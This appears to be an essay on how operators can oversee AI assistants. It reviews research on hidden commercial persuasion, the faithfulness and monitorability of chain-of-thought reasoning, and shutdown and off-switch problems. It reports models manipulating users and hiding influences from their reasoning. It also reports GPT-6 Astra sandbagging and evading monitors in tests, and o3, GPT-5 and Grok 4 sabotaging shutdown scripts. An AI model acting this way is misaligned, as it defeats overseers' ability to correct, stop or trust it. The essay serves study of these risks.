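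Participants in those scenarios had nothing at stake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book that they could keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot that actively promoted them. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and results did not differ significantly between models.

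Only 22.3% of the readers who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, this fell to 14.6%. The share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%, but was still far higher than with the search page. The sponsored books were selected at random, so readers who took one had not necessarily chosen badly. The experiment therefore measures how far a chatbot can move a choice, but gives little evidence of how much harm it can do.

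Most people did not suspect anything. Among readers who did report bias in the openly promoting chatbot, 80.1% of the books they named as promoted really were. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) suggests why so few people become suspicious. Many of its participants overlooked manipulation that resembled ordinary chatbot behavior, especially when the chatbot was agreeable or supportive. In one scenario, the assistant enthusiastically endorsed a risky decision to stop taking medication, and several participants accepted the praise as natural. Most participants did see through exaggerated flattery about their personal traits.

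### Mistaken or misleading

An operator who notices that an assistant keeps giving bad advice still has to work out why. Jones and colleagues tested this with 123 undergraduates, who answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability and then discussed five of them with an advisor, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations for one group, in half of them for another, and in none for a third. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

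An advisor that had been wrong on all four previous questions still persuaded people to switch on the fifth 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. When asked afterwards why the advisor had said incorrect things, this group rated accidental error at 5.7 on a seven-point scale and deliberate instruction to mislead at 5.9. The two ratings were even closer in the other groups. People could tell that the advice was bad but had little idea whether the advisor was ignorant or working against them.

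The advisor with a perfect record persuaded people of a false answer 96% of the time, although only 24 participants were in this position. The researchers had assigned the fifth answer separately, so the four good answers before it did not make it any more likely to be true. An assistant that advised well until a decision affected its own objective would benefit from the same trust.

Participants in this experiment had unusually good feedback. Across Jones and colleagues' four experiments, people who learned the correct answers followed helpful advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, people followed helpful advisors 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%.

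### Expertise and explanations

Most of these participants knew little about the question they were given. Operators usually know more, but there is little evidence that this protects them. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), software developers worked with a coding assistant that suggested insecure code because the researchers had tampered with its training data. Developers who used it to generate code became more likely to include vulnerabilities, regardless of their security expertise. A developer reading the suggestions would face the same task if the assistant had learned to suggest insecure code without tampering.

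*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Adding visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

One standard team-player remedy is to have the machine explain its recommendations, on the theory that people who know the reasons for a recommendation can tell when it is bad. But an explanation is the machine's own report, like the reasoning some models write before they answer, and it may be false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested the effect of false explanations. The researchers showed 1,192 people true and false news headlines. Some people saw only an incorrect label with the headlines, and others also saw a reason for the label. GPT-3, already an old model by then, wrote the reasons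 by completing the words "This is false because" or "This is true because". The deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

How useful an explanation is seems to depend on how hard it is to check. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If the assistant tells the fleet manager that the vibration is normal for a truck of that age, she would need to do some research to check. If it has to cite the sensor log entry and the manufacturer's limit, she can compare two numbers. An assistant with divergent objectives would have reason to prefer the first kind of explanation, so she should not let it choose which kind to give.

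### How persuasive current models are

The best evidence on recent models comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the people to be persuaded were 6,923 online volunteers.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours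 of coaching with the same AI and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

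The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

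This suggests that an operator could cap the length and pace of the assistant's messages without knowing its objectives. The cap needs to be enforced externally, because models don't reliably keep to a length they are given. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed a target length only loosely, so the researchers had to keep adjusting the request to bring the average down. A capped assistant could still do harm, since a coached champion debater is still very persuasive.

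These results are hard to apply to operators at work. Participants judging a policy proposal had no gauge to read, whereas a fleet manager can send a mechanic to look at the bearing. Operators are also answerable for the result, while participants risked little with a donation of at most £1. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about an issue (5.4 points against 7.0), but the difference is modest and concerns general knowledge, not professional skill.

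Other differences may leave operators more exposed. The participants were talking to a stranger, while an operator may have used the same assistant every day for months and seen it do well. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That is reassuring about political opinions, but it matters less when an assistant seeks approval for one action, because the effect has to last only until the operator approves it.

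Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a 2026 frontier model with a hidden aim advised operators doing their own jobs. The coding study used much older technology, and the clinical study tested biased advice in written cases. The results from shoppers and online volunteers show that current models can steer people without their noticing, but they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a control room.

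### Warning people

The obvious precaution is to tell operators that the assistant may have an agenda. Such warnings seem to work fairly well in politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 participants a short notice that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The notice cut the shift in attitudes by about half. Telling participants which way the model would argue had no significant further effect.

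A similar warning helped the book buyers much less. When Salvi and colleagues told readers that the chatbot would promote some titles and labeled each one "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose a promoted title, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without a warning. The difference may be due to the tasks. Someone with an opinion on housing policy can ignore the chatbot and keep that opinion, but someone looking for an unfamiliar book needs suggestions from somewhere. Operators who depend on an assistant to find the options are probably more like the book buyers.

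Warning people at the moment of manipulation can also help them resist it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a separate program that watched a conversation and alerted the user when it detected manipulation. They tested it with 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a work presentation. The alerts reduced the rate at which people followed the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, but a version that also made people type a response did not significantly reduce it. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the alerts did not significantly change participants' reported awareness.

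The largest effect comes from a more detailed interface, tested in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 488 people sought advice from a model pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface pointed out the model's tactics and the incentive behind them during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less toward that objective. However, the researchers had given the model its objective, so they knew what to disclose. If nobody knew a machine's objective, a warning system would have to rely on the machine's tactics alone. Those tactics may not include flattery or pressure; the assistant in the truck example used only the order of a list.

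### What suspicion costs

Any of these measures could also make people reject good advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that human factors researchers distinguish over-reliance on automation from disuse, which false alarms often cause. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, people switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases after using the neutral assistant, and an operator who ignored every assistant would forgo that help. The experiments on warnings mostly do not measure this harm. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI, but they did not test whether their notice also weakens honest persuasion. Everyone in Smith and colleagues' study talked to a manipulative model, so the study cannot show how the same interface would affect a user's opinion of an honest one.

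Designers could instead restrict what the assistant knows about its operator. This would keep it from tailoring its omissions to the fleet manager, but also from tailoring its help. It would have to explain bearings to a manager who was once a mechanic, or give everyone all 40 readings and leave them to find the important one.

The restriction would also provide less protection than it seems to. Personal information can make a model more persuasive, according to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, but the AI that beat the debaters got its advantage mostly from the number of claims it made, and an assistant can make many claims without a model of the reader. A narrower restriction looks more promising. The assistant could be allowed to know which records the manager has opened, but not how tired or hurried she seems, and a separate program could put any reading outside the manufacturer's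 limits at the top of the page. She would keep most of the help, and the assistant would lose control over the few items that matter most for safety.

General suspicion is a crude defense because it leads people to discount good and bad advice alike. Feedback worked better in experiments by Jones and colleagues, where people who learned the correct answers followed helpful advisors more often and unhelpful ones less often than people who did not. Operators rarely get feedback that quickly. A worn bearing may last for months, and when it fails, the manager may not connect the failure with a summary she read in the spring. She could get some feedback sooner by having a mechanic inspect a few randomly chosen trucks that the assistant recommends keeping in service, so that the assistant cannot predict which ones will be checked.

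## Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

The fleet manager could also ask the assistant why it wants to keep a truck on the road. Challenge 5 requires agents to reveal their status and intentions, and a language model can at least describe its own in plain words. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the nearest current equivalent to what Klein and colleagues asked for, and developers use separate programs to monitor it for signs of misbehavior. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said such a monitor would probably have caught its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face if it had been running.

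But the machine writes this text itself, and a language model can write a false sentence as easily as a true one. A robot arm, by contrast, has to take a longer path to disguise its goal.

### What a costless message can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a well-informed sender can tell a receiver when the two want somewhat different outcomes. The simplest case of their model fits the truck example.

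Suppose a truck's condition m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (scrap) and 1 (as new). The manager wants to assign a workload y that matches it, so her loss is (y − m)². The assistant, which was rewarded in training for keeping trucks in service, prefers a slightly heavier workload, so its loss is (y − m − b)². The bias b measures how far apart their aims are.

If the manager believed exact figures, the assistant would do best by adding b to each one. She would learn to subtract b, the assistant would then do better by adding more, and exact figures would stop being believable. Crawford and Sobel show that only coarse messages remain believable, each placing the truck's condition in one of several ranges.

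The manager responds to each message with the midpoint of its range. For a truck on the border between two ranges, the assistant must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or it would misreport trucks near the border. Its preferred workload, the border plus b, must therefore lie halfway between them, which makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. If b = 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Ranges of length x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 fill a scale of length 1 when x = 2/15, so the cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth range would not fit, because the lengths would add up to at least 1.2.

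| Message | Truck's condition | Workload the manager assigns |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor" | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| "Fair" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| "Good" | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

These messages cut the manager's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. But "good" covers more than half of all trucks, so she learns least from the message the assistant would most like to send. A larger bias leaves fewer messages. With two ranges, the lower one has length (1 − 4b)/2, which reaches zero at b = 0.25. At that bias or above, the manager learns nothing from the assistant's messages, even though the assistant knows the truck's condition exactly.

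The calculation assumes that the manager cannot check the message, that she and the assistant interact only once, and that both know the size and direction of the bias. Operators of language models usually know neither, and there may be no bias at all, so the manager cannot use the theory to decide how far to trust a particular assistant. The theory does explain why detail should not reassure her. An assistant with a bias of 0.05 could write three pages about every truck, and a reader who understood its incentives would still learn only "poor", "fair" or "good".

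The result changes when the manager can verify the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of model with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a workshop issues certificates of condition that the assistant can show or withhold but not forge. The assistant will show the certificate of a truck in perfect condition. The manager then knows that a truck without a certificate is less than perfect, and gives it a workload that matches the average of the rest. The assistant therefore gains by showing the next-best certificate too, and so on down to the worst truck, until the manager knows the condition of every truck. The argument fails if some trucks have no certificate, because the assistant can then pass off a bad truck as one of those.

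If the manager makes an inspection of her own, the assistant may tell her less. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that giving the receiver an unbiased signal can reduce how much the sender conveys when losses are quadratic, as they are here. The manager should therefore value an inspection for what it measures and not count on it to make the assistant more forthcoming.

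### Hints that models do not mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models disclose something that changed their answer. As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, the researchers put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. A faithful chain of thought, one that reflects what produced the answer, should mention any hint that changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

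Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and Young looked at the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it also depended on the hint.

| Hint | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
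|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules. They were least likely to acknowledge following an expert or their own earlier answer, and an operator could easily introduce either influence by accident.

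These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the Anthropic figure. Young thinks more explicit hints may be one reason. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a chain of thought omits something. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that chains of thought frequently diverge from a model's real decision process, and reports that 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems treated them as a way to interpret the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint is not the same as reasoning unfaithfully, because the computation inside a model may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account.

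That objection applies less to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign was that a model would give the same answer to two contradictory questions and argue for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

### Reasoning that the model needs

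A language model's chain of thought can be either working or a report. Someone doing a long multiplication on paper writes down the digits to carry because they are hard to keep in mind, and this is working. If a colleague later asks how they got the answer, the account they compose is a report, and they can leave out whatever they like.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning sometimes works. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by passing information through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to go through the written text, which the model reads back in as it continues.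 People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language.

When a task is hard enough, a model therefore has to write out some of the reasoning that matters. On easier tasks it may still write out its reasoning from habit, but Korbak and colleagues consider that less robust. They do not claim that the written reasoning is complete, since a model might write harmless reasoning and do the incriminating part internally, and some dangerous actions may not take much reasoning.

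A chain of thought can therefore be useful without being fully faithful. The more practical property is monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* provides the strongest evidence for this view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave three models from 2025 math problems that were too hard for them to solve unaided, and clues to the answers. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue. METR found that the clues it reused from Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that the models could use them without writing anything down, so it added clues that required some reasoning to use.

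METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clues, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not. The models usually ignored clues unless METR pushed them with a rather unnatural prompt, which METR acknowledges may have made them more open than usual. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. They often followed simple hints without saying so, but did this much less with hints that required computation.

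Evaluators can also alter a chain of thought partway through and see whether the answer changes. Korbak and colleagues note that if it rarely does, the text may contribute little to how the model computes its answer.

Young's data allow a rough comparison between the models' reasoning and the answers they gave the user. By a keyword count, the 12 models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Young attributes the gap to suppression, but that may be too strong, since the prompt asked for a single choice, which left little room for an explanation. Still, an operator who saw only the answers would have missed most of these acknowledgments.

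### Hiding the reasoning from graders

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another model) scores the attempts, and the scores shape the model's later behavior. If the grader sees only the results, training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning except to help produce good results. If the grader also sees the reasoning, training rewards reasoning that appeals to the grader, and the chain of thought becomes a message to the grader, much like the assistant's messages to the manager. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing specific content can teach a model to hide a bad intention without changing its behavior.

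For this reason, developers who want to keep the chain of thought informative hide it from graders, though mistakes are easy to make. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown graders the reasoning during some of the training for its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

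Training a model's answers to please people may also affect the reasoning behind them, even when graders see only the answers, because the same parts of the model often produce both. Korbak and colleagues stop short of recommending that developers show users the chain of thought. Users who saw it could report problems, but developers might then feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe.

This creates a difficulty for challenge 5. Klein and colleagues wanted designers to make a machine's intentions obvious, but a designer who rewards a language model for stating its intentions clearly may get clear statements that are a less reliable guide to what it will do. Leaving the reasoning unrewarded preserves its value as evidence, but Korbak and colleagues think some forms of supervision might teach models to reason more safely. An absolute rule against supervising the reasoning would give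 up that possible benefit.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks it had been told to carry out. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

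OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. Another model acted as the monitor and answered questions about the model's actions, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra.

| What the monitor could read | Monitorability of Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
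| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every case. In one set of health questions, a change the testers made shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. The higher score for actions and answers is partly good news, because in some tests Astra's answers acknowledged an influence more often. In another test, however, Astra scored higher because it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation, not because it was less inclined to hide one.

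OpenAI also measures whether a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can do this may also be able to shape its reasoning for other purposes. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring.

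GPT-5.5 could barely shape its chain of thought on request, so the text was closer to a gauge reading than a statement, which is unusual for a self-reported signal. Astra's chain of thought is closer to a statement because the model has more control over it. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so its written reasoning should remain informative when it cannot do the task without it.

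Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that training put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought. Hiding the reasoning from graders was apparently not enough to prevent the increase. It was correlated with a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning, but OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

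That ability also reduces the range of tasks for which the model needs to write anything. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested models without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions and estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. The figure was just over three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for leading models it has doubled roughly every year for six years. The paper's median forecasts exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with substantial uncertainty. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that Astra may have brought a roughly tenfold increase. Ten times GPT-5.5's figure would exceed the forecast for 2030, although the two sets of tests may not be comparable.

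A model's architecture can have the same effect. Media reports say that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so do more reasoning before it writes anything. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this and is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

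Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models but still reasons legibly, and that Anthropic found slightly greater control in Claude Mythos 5.1. The companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to the raw chain of thought, but not to give it to every customer, partly because competitors could use the text to train their own models. The fleet manager would therefore probably have to rely on someone else to read her assistant's reasoning.

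A monitor should check a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that had access to actions did significantly better than those that had only the reasoning, and a sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production system did worse because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert, which pages the security team.

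A model's actions alone often cannot show what it intends. A model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or be holding back, and its actions can look the same in both cases. Its actions also do not show whether it has noticed it is being tested. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, 9.6% of Astra's runs contained reasoning that showed awareness of a test, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. These figures come from the chain of thought, so they miss any awareness that a model does not write down. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the figure could fall even if they notice tests more often.

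### Reading the model's activations

The other place to look is in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One method is to train a small program, called a probe, to recognize patterns in them. Young suggests that such methods could reveal gaps in a chain of thought, citing research that searched a model's activations for information about whether an answer was correct when its written reasoning contained none. In the truck example, a probe might show that the assistant had registered the vibration reading as a sign of danger, even if neither its reasoning nor its summary mentioned it.

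Activations are much closer to independent measurement than a chain of thought is. The developer's software copies them directly from the computation, so the model does not have to describe itself, and they exist even when the model writes nothing. They would be most useful when a model can do the task without written reasoning, which Astra has made more common.

The numbers are harder to interpret. Researchers have to train the probe on examples where they know the answer, and with deception they often don't. A probe trained on models that were told to lie might miss a model that misleads people for reasons of its own. Developers would also have to keep the probe's results out of training. Otherwise they would reward the model for producing activations that the probe classifies as harmless, which is the same mistake as letting graders see the reasoning.

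Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability would need further research breakthroughs to become a reliable, practical tool for overseeing agents. More than a year later, OpenAI's system card still lists activation monitoring among the alternatives the company is investigating. The card also says that OpenAI will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations.

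In the meantime, interpretability could help check the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether the words that a monitor considers important also stand out in the model's internals. If the assistant's reasoning discussed the brakes at length but its activations suggested that the brakes had little influence on its recommendation, the explanation would deserve less trust. This check requires access to the model's internals, so a manager who rents the assistant from a developer would depend on the developer to run it and report the result honestly.

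## Stop commands, scope limits and conflicts of goals

An operator who cannot find out what goal a machine is pursuing can still tell it to stop. Stop commands fall under directability, challenge 4 on the team-player list. Goal negotiation (challenge 7) and the Basic Compact's duty to signal withdrawal (challenge 1) concern what should happen before anyone has to give that command.

Klein and colleagues write that, besides signaling to each other, participants in the Compact typically have to relax their own shorter-term goals so that the team can pursue longer-term ones. A stop command is an extreme case, because the machine has to abandon what it is doing, even if the operator assigned it that work an hour earlier.

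People use "off switch" for both commands and external enforcement. Suppose the fleet manager's assistant can also book trucks, and she wants it to stop. She can send it a command, which works only if the assistant obeys. Or she can revoke its login to the booking system, a form of external enforcement that doesn't depend on the assistant's obedience.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person it works for, but it is unsure how much a particular action is worth to her. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either permit it or switch the robot off.

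Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she can tell which. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, she permits the good actions and stops the bad ones, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected loss she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot like this never does worse by deferring to a rational person, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either way.

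Besides the robot's goal, the proof assumes that the robot describes the action truthfully, that it then does what it proposed, and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

The value of waiting also depends on the person judging correctly. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should act at once if she is wrong more than 40% of the time. In this example, the robot has a reason to defer only if her error rate is lower than its estimate of the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good would override someone who is wrong 2% of the time.

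A robot should sometimes not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a robot that is wrongly sure of itself would override a competent adult. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

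### A machine with its own payoff

Now suppose the machine gains 5 whenever it acts, whatever the action is worth to the person. Her judgment is as good as before, so she still permits the action 60% of the time.

| Option | Robot that seeks what is best for her | Machine that gains 5 by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 6 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |

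The first robot learns from her decision whether the action is good, while the second only faces a 40% chance of losing 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise find that the robot never does better by waiting when they replace the person with a random event unrelated to the action's value. Making the machine less sure of what she wants, or having a person who judges better, helps in the aligned case but makes no difference here.

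A safeguard that defeats more than 40% of attempts to bypass her would give this machine a reason to wait, without changing its goal. If an attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the machine with nothing, it is worth 5q, which is less than the 3 from waiting when q is below 0.6. But the machine would still gain from her approval. Proposing an action and waiting for an answer is about the simplest form of goal negotiation, and it gives this machine an opportunity to persuade her. If describing its proposals selectively raised the rate at which she says yes from 60% to 90%, waiting would be worth 4.5.

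The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves a more general result in *The Shutdown Problem*. Agents that meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to keep people from pressing their shutdown button, or try to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI agent with some regard for human preferences might do the same, and an urgent request would also be evidence that continuing will end badly.

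I think this is a fair objection to treating shutdown resistance as nearly inevitable. In the example above, the machine would wait if respecting her decision were worth more than 2 to it. The theorem cannot show whether training gives a particular machine that much regard for its operator.

Another approach is to train the machine not to favor longer runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently while being as likely to end up with a short game as a long one. The agents learned to do both nearly optimally. Thorstad objects that if pressing a button extends the game, these agents press it only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. This may be acceptable for a machine with divergent objectives, but it also makes an honest machine less useful.

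### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported that some language models sabotage their own shutdown to finish a task. In the fullest version of the study, which Thorstad summarizes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of math problems and required them to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

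The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

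Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and nobody had told them to put shutdown ahead of it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions also explained why some models resisted after researchers told them to comply. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version.

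| Version of the test | Episodes in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task, no advance instruction | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

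The 7% cannot be compared with Palisade's figures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except running the command immediately as a failure, including trying to save the answers first. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 samples each. In the version with the advance instruction, 89% of the episodes where Gemini failed to comply included reasoning that the notice might be part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions, and that this test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They did not claim that their wording would work in other settings.

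Palisade's researchers reply that they never claimed the models have a survival drive, and they agree that the models resist shutdown largely to complete the task. But they dispute the remedy, because they had already tried telling the models that shutdown takes precedence, and this did not eliminate resistance in every model. They also point out that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, whereas they say they found the resistance on about their second attempt.

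The two groups therefore agree that a capable model may disable a shutdown script that interferes with its assigned task, which is what matters most to an operator. The operator loses control whether the model is trying to preserve itself or to finish its math problems, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the model cannot tell which of two instructions takes priority, the problem is a lack of common ground, and a clearer instruction may solve it, as it apparently did for Gemini.

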